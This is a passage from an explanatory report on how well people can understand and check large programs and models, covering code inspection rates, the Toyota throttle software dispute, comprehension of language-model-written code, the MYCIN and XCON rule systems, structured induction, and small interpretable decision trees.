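People also make mistakes when they trace very short programs. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, collected suspicious patterns from code that was known to be confusing, including winners of a contest for obscure C programs. They then asked 73 participants to work out by hand what small snippets would do. They use the term "atom of confusion" for a tiny pattern that a computer handles without ambiguity but people often misread, and that has a clearer equivalent. Some of these patterns raised error rates by as much as 60%, according to van de Wetering and colleagues, who list examples like these:

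| C code | Tempting reading | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `V1 = V2++;` | V1 gets the increased value | V1 gets the old value, then V2 goes up by one |
| `printf("%d", 013);` | It prints 13 | It prints 11, because a leading zero means base 8 |
| `if (V) F(); G();` | G runs only if V is true | G always runs |

Layout can mislead people in the same way. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) gives an example in which an `else` lines up with the first of two `if` statements but belongs to the second. Readers who trust the indentation compute the wrong result.

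*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) describes a second experiment from the 2017 work, in which 43 people also made significantly more errors on confusing versions of longer programs than on clearer ones. In an eye-tracking study, *Seeing confusion through a new lens*, making the order of operations explicit cut the time people spent on that part of the code by 38.6% and the number of attempts they needed by 28%.

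These atoms are common in real software. In *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018) searched 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, for 15 kinds of atom. They found more than 3.6 million, or about one every 23 lines. Changes that fixed bugs were 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove an atom. This suggests that atoms contribute to bugs, though bug fixes may simply affect messier code.

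The figure for C and C++ does not apply directly to generated artifacts in other languages. Python has no `++`, rejects `013` and groups lines by indentation. Of 14 atoms that researchers translated into Java, only 7 led students to make significantly more mistakes. The two language models that van de Wetering and colleagues tested on C++ snippets also removed most kinds of atom. But code without atoms can still mislead readers. For example, `average_overdue` is misleading but contains none of the patterns in the table.

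### Lines an hour

One way to stop people from guessing is to make them trace the code together. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM did this with teams of about four: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each member first studied the material alone. Then, in a meeting, one of them paraphrased it aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the team looked for errors. They noted the errors but did not discuss fixes. Fagan found that people needed training or prompting to find errors, and gave them checklists of common ones.

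Code inspection was slow. For systems software, such as parts of an operating system, Fagan planned for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. Meetings lasted at most two hours, because people started to miss errors after that, and a team could hold two a day. Simpler software went faster. At the insurer Aetna, inspectors of a 4,439-statement business program covered 709 statements an hour in preparation and 539 in meetings.

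At Aetna, inspections of the design and the code together found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another 8, and none appeared in six months of use, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. In one systems project, inspections caught about two thirds of the errors reported during development. These percentages leave out errors that nobody found. The people who had designed and written the code were also in the room, an advantage that an outside auditor lacks.

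Most modern reviews are less formal. One person reads a colleague's change on a screen and leaves comments. The best-known figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months, ending in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results, which come from Smart Bear, the company that sold Cisco its review software. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they had more than 200 lines to read. Smart Bear concludes that a reviewer who covers over 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. It recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes.

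The limits are plausible and roughly in line with Fagan's, but the Cisco data are not enough to determine them exactly. Large changes may simply contain fewer defects per line, for example because they include a lot of routine code. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, or 1,280 lines each on average, so much of this reading must have exceeded the recommended limits. Conley notes that the analysts did not consider the logged defects fully reliable. They instead took their defect statistics from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews, and counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect.

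That definition is broad, and many of the defects it covers do not affect what a program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews. They found that 75% had no effect on visible behaviour, and that fixing these made the code easier to understand or change. Smart Bear expects reviewers to find about 15 defects an hour. If the same share applied to those, only about four of the 15 would affect what the program does.

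### From 1,000 lines to 50,000

These rates make it possible to estimate how long a large program takes to read. For *L* lines of systems software, a team of four working at Fagan's rates needs

$$4\left(\frac{L}{125}+\frac{L}{150}\right) \approx 0.059\,L$$

person-hours for preparation and meetings. A single reviewer working at 400 lines an hour needs far less:

| Lines | One reviewer | Days, at 4 hours of reading a day | Team of four |
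|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 hours | under 1 | 59 person-hours |
| 10,000 | 25 hours | 6 | 587 person-hours |
| 50,000 | 125 hours | 31 | 2,933 person-hours |

One person can review a thousand lines in a morning. The generated functions in one of Poesia and Sampaio's chess models reached 50,000 lines. Working four hours a day, one reviewer would need more than six working weeks to read them, and a full team would need about 37 weeks. Organizations have done reviews on this scale. A typical release of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch, with about half a million new or changed lines, could require 1,500 inspections of about 330 lines each, with four or more people at each inspection.

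Even the full procedure would miss about 400 errors in 50,000 lines if the error rates were the same as in the Aetna program. Modern code may start with fewer errors, but inspection may also work less well on large programs. All these rates come from reading code in pieces, and the table assumes that the last piece is as easy to check as the first. But a reviewer who reaches the final function on day 31 may need to remember a detail from day 2, such as whether a weight was in pounds or kilograms.

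### Two readings of Toyota's throttle software

Experts have read at least one very large program very carefully and still disagreed about it. In the 2000s, drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. The US road-safety agency asked NASA to find out whether the electronics, including the throttle-control software, could be responsible. According to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*, 30 NASA engineers worked on the study for ten months and examined more than 280,000 lines of code. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* lists their methods, including programs that scan code for likely errors, exhaustive checks of simplified models of the logic, and simulations.

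When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results in 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA's own conclusion was narrower. A critical report for Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a vehicle-safety firm, quotes NASA as finding that the throttle electronics were not the "likely cause of large throttle openings", which does not rule them out as a cause.

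Michael Barr, a software engineer, later reached a very different conclusion as an expert witness for people suing Toyota. He and three colleagues had access to the code in a secure room for about 18 months. In his slides for the *Bookout v. Toyota* trial, Barr argued that the 2005 Camry's software had defects that could cause unintended acceleration. The software ran 24 tasks side by side. One of them, called Task X in the slides, both calculated the throttle position and ran most of the safety checks. Barr argued that a single flipped bit in memory could stop this task and leave the throttle stuck. In a vehicle test with the task stopped, the car accelerated for 30 seconds and no safety check intervened.

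NASA probably did not lack reading time. At Fagan's rates, a team would need about 16,000 person-hours for 280,000 lines, and 30 engineers working full-time for ten months have about three times as many. Barr's explanation is that NASA had the wrong information about things outside the code it read:

| Subject | What NASA had, according to Barr | What Barr reports |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Toyota's statement that the main chip's memory detected and corrected them | It had no such protection |
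| Working space for function calls | Toyota's figure of 41% in use at most | 94%, because Toyota's analysis had left out many functions |
| Separate chip that monitors the main one | No source code | Barr's team read the code and found that the chip missed some failures |

A reader could understand every line of the main program and still be wrong about how the car would behave if the memory protection did not exist. For the same reason, inspecting a generated program can require checking the libraries it uses and the hardware it runs on as well.

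Barr's account is one side's evidence in a lawsuit. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argues that the testimony does not withstand technical scrutiny, though its author's company has since worked for several carmakers. Barr acknowledged that he could not be completely certain which defect had caused the crash, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. The jury's 2013 verdict against Toyota does not settle the technical dispute.

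Testing could not easily settle the question either. Each of the 24 tasks can be running or stopped, so there are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, combinations, even without counting the car's speed or what the driver is doing. The program was also badly tangled. Barr reports that it had more than 11,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change, and that the function for the throttle angle had a cyclomatic complexity above 100. A better-organized program of the same length might have been easier to agree about.

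### Code that a model wrote

The evidence on machine-written code comes from much smaller programs. Ye and colleagues found in May 2026 that code from language models was about as readable as human code overall, but they compared only single Python functions of 5 to 100 lines. The models' code scored higher than the human version in 57% of comparisons on functions from real projects and 51% on programming puzzles. The less readable human functions most often lacked necessary comments or had an inconsistent style. The models' typical faults included needless complexity, redundant comments and unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries.

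A statistical model produced these scores, so no person had to understand the functions. The model was trained on 360 snippets that people had labelled as readable or not, and at best it reproduced those labels 77.5% of the time. Neat layout, which language models are good at, raises such a score. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a less favourable result from CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code reviews. In 470 open-source pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program), readability problems were more than three times as common when AI had helped to write the code. CodeRabbit has an interest in finding problems, but it looked at changes to whole projects, which can have problems that no single function would reveal.

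Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested understanding directly. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one Java method alone and another with help from a language model, and only read the description of a third. The tasks were small: removing the final line break from a text, working out grades and calculating an invoice. The finished methods had to pass a set of tests. The researchers then planted four errors in each method the person had produced, and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the person to find them:

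| Code | Planted errors found | Average time | Marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Participants were 20% faster on code they had written alone than on code from the model, and found 11% more of the errors in it. Part of this advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own methods, compared with 34% of those they found in methods they had written with the model.

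Oertel and colleagues call the gap cognitive debt, meaning that a person understands a program too little for a task they need to do with it. The debt was small in this study, where using the model saved ten minutes of writing, added half a minute of searching, and led to a few missed errors. Three participants thought the difference in understanding was negligible for such small tasks but would grow with larger ones. People who copied more of the model's code into their solution, or more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error.

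The unseen code is the most relevant case for inspection, because auditors usually start with code they have not seen before. Participants knew that the method contained errors and had a description of what it should do, but they still missed a third of the errors. They were looking for several errors in a short method, whereas an auditor may be looking for one in thousands of lines, or for none.

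Oertel and colleagues also summarise four other experiments on how AI help affects understanding:

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Learn one unfamiliar Python library | Lower quiz scores with AI help, especially for people who had the AI write the code |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Build a website | Lower scores on questions about their own code with a coding agent than with a chatbot |
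| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Work on an existing program | Better performance with AI, but no better understanding |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | Programming and comprehension tasks | No major difference in understanding |

The results mostly suggest that people learn less about a program when they write less of it themselves. None of these experiments tested what happens after months of work on a large program.

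In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis suggests why people might not notice the gap. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand soon find out if they have misunderstood it, because their change doesn't work, but someone who approves a working change from an AI system gets no such warning. Spinellis adds that models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, a kind of fault that top-down reading tends to miss. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, however, people's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance to some extent, so reviewers can partly tell when they don't understand the code.

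### How much of it anyone reads

People in these experiments were asked to read the code, but in practice people now approve some machine-written code without reading it. Osmani reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median review time rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. The 31.3% increase doesn't show what share of pull requests went unread. Faros also sells products to the teams it measures.

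Anthropic's own figures, cited by Osmani, show that only 16% of the company's pull requests received a substantive review before it introduced an automated reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. The increase came from a machine reading more code, so it doesn't show that people read more. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, more than one review in five now involves an AI agent. These figures don't measure what share of AI-written code a person reads before anyone uses it, but they make it unlikely that people still read all of it closely.

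Agents can already write programs far larger than any in the comprehension experiments. In early 2026, a team of Anthropic's agents took about two weeks to write a C compiler of roughly 100,000 lines, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. A person reading 400 lines an hour for four hours a day would need more than 60 working days to read it once.

Osmani thinks a person can no longer read every line, and recommends reading riskier changes more closely. On Osmani's own projects, coding agents sort incoming changes into those that look safe, those that need work and those that look dangerous. Osmani then spends a few minutes on each safe-looking change and much longer on the dangerous ones. This is a sensible use of limited reading time, but a serious fault gets only a quick look if the agent wrongly sorts the change containing it as safe.

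## Can structure and naming keep a large rule system readable?

When a program is too long to read at once, engineers divide it into named parts and read those instead. People who built large rule systems in the 1970s and 1980s found that hundreds of short, plain rules could still be very hard to understand, so they also divided their systems into named parts.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN, a program from Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. People wrote its hundreds of rules by hand with the help of doctors, so its problems didn't come from a learning algorithm. Here is one of the rules, slightly reworded:

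```
IF    the infection is meningitis
AND   the evidence is only circumstantial
AND   the meningitis is bacterial
AND   the patient is over 17
AND   the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  possible causes: Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3), E. coli (0.2)
```

The numbers give the strength of the evidence. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, showed that only the last of the rule's five conditions is evidence that the two bacteria are the cause. The first three set the context, and their order makes MYCIN settle whether the patient has meningitis before it considers what kind. The age condition is a screen that keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. When Clancey removed the context and screening conditions from MYCIN's rules, the vast majority had a single condition left.

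Clancey discovered this while trying to use the rules to teach medical students. MYCIN could already explain itself in a limited way. A user who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the rule that needed the answer, and could type WHY again to see the rule that needed that one. These explanations were accurate, but they contained only what was in the rules, and Clancey found three things missing:

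- **Strategy:** the plan for deciding which possibilities to consider first.
- **Structure:** how diseases and findings are classified. No rule stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.
- **Support:** the reason a rule is correct. Alcoholism matters in the rule above because it lets bacteria from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and because it weakens the patient's defences.

Readers could also mistake the order of the rules for a deliberate plan. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543), and a student looking for a medical reason would not have found one.

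Missing reasons matter most when a rule shouldn't apply. One MYCIN rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under 8. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge whether a child's infection is dangerous enough to justify breaking the rule. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule for combining two antibiotics that doesn't mention that the drugs strengthen each other.

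Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a new version that stored these kinds of knowledge separately. Under one general strategy rule, for example, the program pursued unusual causes if there were any, and a separate classification listed those of bacterial meningitis. A reader could learn the strategy once instead of inferring it from dozens of rules. But the conversion took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, because the text of those rules left out much of what NEOMYCIN needed. Rules that an algorithm has fitted to data may have no author to consult.

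### Six thousand rules at Digital

Digital Equipment Corporation used a much larger rule system, XCON, to work out how the parts of each computer it sold should fit together. Customers could choose among hundreds of components, so few orders were alike. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is about 12 rules every working day. Someone who took six months to read the whole system would find that roughly a quarter of it had changed in the meantime.

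XCON did its job well, so its size was mainly a problem for the people who had to change it. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach. Digital eventually created a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. A company is unlikely to rewrite a working program unless it has become very hard to change.

In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) blame maintenance problems on rules whose purpose is not stated. A reader can see what such a rule does to the data but not what it is for, as with the age condition in MYCIN. *A State Transition Model for Building Rule-Based Systems* (1989) argues that rules suit small independent inferences but not the overall structure of a solution.

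Yen and colleagues propose making each rule call a named operation. One of their rules displays a car's status whenever the driver's door is open. Separate pieces of text, which they call methods, define what "display status" does, such as showing one warning if a tyre is low and another if the brake fluid is low. A reader needs only the rule to see when the warnings appear, and someone can add a battery warning without changing the rule.

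The named operation still doesn't show which method will run when several fit the situation. Yen and colleagues let the programmer specify this explicitly, for example by running all of them. By default, their design prefers more specific methods and then the one defined last. A reader who doesn't know this could understand the rule and every method and still expect two warnings where the driver gets one. The tie-breaking function in a decision set creates the same difficulty. The paper demonstrates the design on small examples and doesn't test whether people understand the result better.

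### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who proposed the three levels of learner, used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can follow. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) describes a program inside the window as having the right balance between how much it stores and how much it computes.

Chess endings have examples on both sides of the window. Nobody could memorise the database that Michie and Hayes-Michie used, though looking up a move in it takes no calculation. A program that is given only the rules of chess and searches every line of play might fit on a few pages, but nobody could carry out the search by hand.

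Decision trees seemed likely to fall between these extremes. Researchers used ID3 to learn trees that classified chess endgame positions by how soon one side would win. The trees tested board features that people had carefully chosen. They were far smaller than a database and quick to apply, but according to Ai, chess experts had trouble understanding them because they were so complex.

### Splitting the problem before learning

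Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, developed a remedy called structured induction and published a book on it in 1987. Shapiro's main example was an ending in which one side has a king and rook and the other has a king and a pawn one step from promotion. Instead of growing a single tree for the whole ending, Shapiro worked with a chess expert's division of the problem:

1. The expert states the main question, such as whether a side can win, and lists a few facts that would settle it.
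2. A computer can read some of these facts directly off the board. Each of the others becomes a named question with its own short list of facts, and the expert keeps dividing until a computer can determine every fact at the bottom.
3. Starting at the bottom, the expert supplies examples with correct answers for each question, and an algorithm of the ID3 type grows a small tree from them.
4. The answer from that tree becomes a single test in the tree above it.

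A loan example shows how much text this can save. Suppose a lender approves applicants who meet at least two of three standards: secure income, modest debts and a good payment record. An applicant meets a standard if at least two of its three yes-or-no facts are true. The smallest tree for "at least two of three" has five tests and six leaves, three for yes and three for no. The decision and the three standards each need one such tree, which makes 20 tests in total.

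To write this as a single tree, someone has to replace each test of a standard with the five tests that define it, and copy whatever follows onto every leaf:

| | Structured | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 4 | 1 |
| Tests in total | 20 | 125 |
| Leaves in the largest tree | 6 | 126 |
| Most tests for one applicant | 9 | 9 |

Dividing the model into small trees shortens its text, but tracing the hardest applicant means checking nine facts in either version. The division therefore mainly helps people who want to understand the whole model. They can also check each small tree separately, for example by asking a credit specialist whether the standard for modest debts makes sense.

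The algorithm grows the trees, but an expert must think of the intermediate questions, name them and provide examples at every level. If the expert divides the problem poorly, some of the trees will be large again. Clancey warned of the same burden when he proposed a more organised language for rules. He said it could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", which may take considerable help and patience. This work may be worthwhile for a dosing guide that thousands of doctors will use for years. It is harder to justify for a model that someone refits every month, because new data may require a different division.

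### Names that machines invent

An algorithm can also look for the division itself. In inductive logic programming, a method of learning rules about relations, a predicate is a named condition, such as "X is the mother of Y". Some systems can invent new predicates while they learn. Suppose one has to define "grandparent" and knows only "mother" and "father". Without a new predicate it needs four rules, because each of the two generations can be a mother or a father. With one, it needs three:

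```
p(X, Y)            if  mother(X, Y)
p(X, Y)            if  father(X, Y)
grandparent(X, Y)  if  p(X, Z) and p(Z, Y)
```

The saving grows quickly with the number of generations. Defining great-grandparents takes eight rules without the new predicate, and defining ancestors ten generations back takes 1,024. With the predicate, three rules are enough in every case, although the last rule gets longer with each generation.

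Most people will recognise *p* as "parent", but the algorithm doesn't supply that name. Ute Schmid and colleagues tested how well people understood logic programs with and without invented predicates, in an experiment that Muggleton and colleagues also reported in 2018. Comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained predicates with no meaningful name. An invented predicate can therefore make a program shorter while leaving the reader to work out what it stands for.

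In another experiment in the 2018 paper, people couldn't learn a relation from examples alone but could apply the definition that a program called Metagol had learned from such examples. This is good evidence that a short learned definition can teach people something they would have missed. The experiment covered only one small concept, so it doesn't show how many such definitions a person can combine.

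### Two limits on a useful explanation

Ai tried to make the human window precise. The proposed "cognitive window" sets two bounds on a learned theory, meaning a set of logical rules. One concerns learning the theory. Ai assumes that people learn by searching through possible rule sets, and estimates the size of that search as

$$B = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here *n* is the number of rules a person can take in, *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* is the number of predicates and *j* is the maximum number of conditions per rule. In Ai's experiment, *m* was 4 and *p* and *j* were both 2, so each extra rule makes the search 4 × 2³ = 32 times larger. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities, four about a million and seven about 34 billion. Ai predicts that explaining a theory will do harm if the theory requires a larger search than people can manage.

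The other bound is on the work of applying the rules, which Ai measures by adding up the symbols a person would have to handle. A noughts-and-crosses position counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board. An explanation should help only if following it takes less work than solving the problem from the most basic knowledge that is enough.

Ai tested both bounds with the Island Game, a version of noughts and crosses disguised to keep people from relying on what they already knew. Players take turns claiming territories, and win by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. Everyone learned the concept of a "pair", which is two of a player's territories in a winning line whose third territory is still free. Some then practised with explanations based on a learned theory, and others without.

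The theory covered wins in one, two and three moves. To win in two, a player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. This works because the opponent can block only one pair. Counting pairs saves the player from considering every reply. To win in three, the player makes one pair and must be able to use the two-move rule after the opponent blocks it. Ai counted seven rules in the full written version of the three-move strategy.

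Of 90 people recruited online, Ai analysed 58 whose starting scores were near the average, with 29 in each group:

| Moves needed to win | Result with explanations |
|---|---|
| One | No improvement over learning alone |
| Two | Better than learning alone (*p* = 0.028) |
| Three | Performance fell after the explanations (*p* = 0.005) |

This pattern fits the window's prediction. A rule doesn't make an immediate win easier to spot, but the two-move rule offers a shortcut, while the three-move strategy is too much to take in. Ai's warning about overly demanding theories rests mainly on the three-move result.

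The evidence suggests harm but doesn't establish where the limits are. Ai estimated the first limit from how much of the strategy people in the same experiment could describe afterwards. The online group appeared to manage two rules and a group of students four, so a theory of seven rules would exceed the limit for both. The student trial found no significant effect, and after exclusions it had only nine people, two of them without explanations. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect either, perhaps because adults knew the game too well and schoolchildren had too much to read.

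The limit of two to four rules concerns players who had to absorb a strategy and use it later. People in the alien experiments answered accurately with ten rules, but they had the rules in front of them. The cognitive window is therefore more relevant to teaching than to inspection, where the reader can look back at the text. An earlier program that learned chess strategies used a higher limit of roughly seven rules per definition, based on an old estimate of short-term memory.

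### Learning the parts in order

If people can absorb only a few rules at a time, teaching a large theory in pieces may help. Ai and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two related tasks, in which participants could compare two fruits at a time on a balance. In the merging task, they combined two rows of fruit, each already ordered by weight, into a single ordered row. In the sorting task, they put a jumbled row in order. The tasks are related because merge sort, a common computer method, sorts by merging repeatedly.

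Naming a concept can shorten one definition but lengthen the whole rule set. In the learned rules, using merging as a named concept cut the definition of sorting from five rules to three. But defining merging took another three, so the reader had six rules to learn instead of five. Naming merging would save text only if other definitions used it too.

Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people and analysed 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were near the average. These 79 were in four groups of 19 or 20, which differed in whether people learned merging or sorting first and in whether they saw explanations of merging. People who learned merging first did significantly better at sorting (*p* = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task.

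The order in which people learned the parts therefore mattered more than the machine's explanations. Some of the advantage of learning merging first may come from timing, because that group had practised sorting more recently when they took the final sorting test. Even the people who learned merging first seldom used it to sort. Merge sort matched 10% of their final sorts without explanations and 2.5% with them.

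### When the name is wrong

A reader who skips the definition of a named concept has to rely on the name for its meaning. MYCIN used a concept called "significance" to decide whether an organism found in a laboratory culture should be treated. Over time, the concept grew to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in the sample, a change Clancey called "concept broadening". The program still worked because authors only needed the concept to influence the right conclusions, but the rules became vaguer and harder to change.

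Suppose 40 of a lender's rules use the concept "secure income", and someone fixes one of them by changing the definition to count large savings as income. The other 39 rules now mean something different, although their text is the same. Anyone who learned the old definition will misread all 40. Writing the conditions out in every rule would avoid this, but then a correction would take 40 edits, and somebody might miss a few.

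In 1983 Clancey hoped that a better-organised system could prevent concept broadening. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, instead described concept broadening as an inherent part of how such systems change, and wanted tools that record why people changed a concept and which cases prompted the change. Clancey also had come to think that a design's transparency depends on the habits of the people who use it. For example, the name "compromised host" helps a doctor who thinks of infection as an attack on a weakened body, but it is meaningless to most programmers.

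Even a good summary leaves out detail. One MYCIN rule was a table linking five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid to four types of meningitis. An expert reduced it to a simple pattern, in which values below 40 suggest a virus and values above 100 suggest the other three types. The pattern is far easier to remember than the table, but readers can't tell from it what MYCIN would do with a value of 70.

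The risk of being misled by a name grows when one named concept depends on others. If 2% of names are misleading and a decision relies on 20 of them, the chance that at least one is misleading is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, assuming the errors are independent. Names from a language model need extra care because the model can produce a fluent name for a faulty definition, as with the `average_overdue` function earlier. A reader can test a name by thinking of cases that might fit the name but not the definition, or the reverse, such as someone with large savings and no job.

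### When the parts interact

Structure helps most when the parts affect each other only through a few named results. XCON's 6,200 rules form about 19.2 million pairs, and the rules in any pair might interact. If someone could divide them into 62 groups of 100, a reader would have to check only about 307,000 pairs of rules within groups and the connections between 1,891 pairs of groups, about 98% fewer pairs in total.

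The reduction is real only if rules can't affect other groups in unlisted ways. In a system like XCON, rules read and change a shared set of facts. If a rule about cabinets changes a fact that a rule about cables reads, the two interact even if they are in different groups. Adding headings to the existing rules won't prevent this. The language has to restrict which facts each group can change, or a tool has to find the unlisted effects.

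Some interactions between rules come from the subject matter, so reorganising the rules will not remove them. Clancey found several in MYCIN's rules for meningitis. A rash of small spots normally suggests the bacterium *Neisseria*, unless the patient has leukaemia, which could explain the rash. If a second kind of rash appears, a virus becomes more likely. A head injury is such strong evidence for skin bacteria that the patient's age no longer matters.

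A designer could put the rules for rashes, blood diseases and injuries in separate modules, and each module would be easier to read. But a specialist who checked only the rash module might not notice if the leukaemia exception was missing. To be sure no exception is missing, someone has to consider combinations of findings from different modules, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of rules.

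## Can small models match black boxes on tabular data?

A person can read a small enough model in full, so it avoids most of the trouble that readers had with MYCIN and XCON. But people will choose it over a black box only if it predicts about as well. Algorithms can now find very good small models, and tests on hundreds of datasets give some idea of how much accuracy people lose by using one.

### Charging for every leaf

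Suppose a lender wants a sparse decision tree. It has records of 1,000 past loans, 300 of which ended in default, and sets λ, the size penalty described earlier, at 0.01 per leaf:

| Tree | Loans it gets wrong | Leaves | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone repays | 300 | 1 | 0.300 + 0.01 = 0.310 |
| Split on missed payments | 190 | 2 | 0.190 + 0.02 = 0.210 |
| Also split people without missed payments by income | 184 | 3 | 0.184 + 0.03 = 0.214 |

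The split on missed payments corrects the predictions for 110 loans, far more than the ten needed to justify an extra leaf. The split on income corrects only six, so the algorithm rejects it. If the lender halved λ to 0.005, the two-leaf tree would score 0.200 and the three-leaf tree 0.199, so the algorithm would keep the income split. Which tree is optimal therefore depends on the λ someone chooses.

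### Discarding candidates unexamined

Trying every decision tree quickly becomes impractical, even for small problems. With ten yes-or-no tests, there are 10 full trees of depth one, 1,000 of depth two, ten million of depth three and 10¹⁵ of depth four, if tests can repeat. CORELS, the rule-list algorithm that Rudin used on the Broward County data, avoids most of the equivalent search through rule lists by proving that whole groups of them can't contain the best one.

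The main proof uses mistakes in a partial model that later rules can't correct. In a rule list, the first rule settles the answer for every case it covers. If the best list found so far scores 0.210 and a possible first rule gets 205 of the 1,000 loans wrong, every list that starts with that rule scores at least 0.205 + 0.01 = 0.215, so none of them can beat the best list. With 50 rules to choose from, this comparison eliminates about five million lists of five rules.

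Other bounds follow from the penalty. A tree with 21 leaves has a penalty of 0.21, so it can't beat the two-leaf tree above even if it makes no mistakes. A leaf with fewer than ten misclassified loans is never worth splitting, because no split could remove enough errors to offset the penalty for another leaf. And if 50 borrowers have identical records but 20 of them defaulted, every model gets at least 20 of them wrong, so the algorithm can add those errors to its estimate in advance.

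GOSDT, which researchers including Rudin introduced in 2020, extends this approach to trees. It also recognises when two branches contain the same people. Those who are married and over 30 form the same group whether the tree tests marriage or age first, so GOSDT solves that part of the problem only once. However, it needs yes-or-no tests, and a numeric column with 1,000 different values has 999 possible thresholds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* confirms that algorithms of this kind take much longer to train than ordinary ones. In its classification tests, their accuracy overlapped with that of greedy trees, so the main benefit of optimising is a smaller tree.

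Babbar, McTavish, Rudin and Seltzer reduced the computation needed in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025). Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects everyone, and greedily near the leaves, where it affects few people. SPLIT doesn't guarantee an optimal tree, but it runs orders of magnitude faster than earlier optimal methods with a negligible loss in performance.

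### Why a good small model often exists

A fast search helps only if there is a good small model to find. Rudin and colleagues write that one might find it "absolutely magical" that simple, accurate models exist for so many real datasets. Semenova, Rudin and Parr offer an explanation in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). They consider the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one:

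$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

The Rashomon set is all the models in a large class whose error is within an accepted margin of the best model's. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set contains a large share of the class, it is likely to include a simple model.

In the easiest version of the argument, the simple models are like a random sample from *F*. If a share *r* of all models is good enough and there are *k* simple ones, the chance that at least one simple model is good enough is

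$$1-(1-r)^k$$

If one model in a thousand is good enough, the chance that 5,000 simple models include at least one good enough is 99.3%. If only one in a million is, the chance falls to 0.5%. Small trees aren't a random sample of all models, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that requires only that every complex model has a simple one close to it. Researchers usually can't measure *r* directly, but similar accuracy across very different learning algorithms is a practical sign of a large Rashomon set.

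Noisy outcomes make this more likely. Suppose one model is right about 90% of cases and a simpler one about 86%, but chance events then reverse 30% of the outcomes. A model with accuracy *a* now scores

$$0.3 + (1 - 2\times 0.3)\,a$$

The two scores fall to 66% and 64.4%, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6. On a test set of 1,000 cases, a researcher would struggle to tell the models apart. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds that noise makes complex models generalise worse, so people who test on held-out data tend to choose simpler ones.

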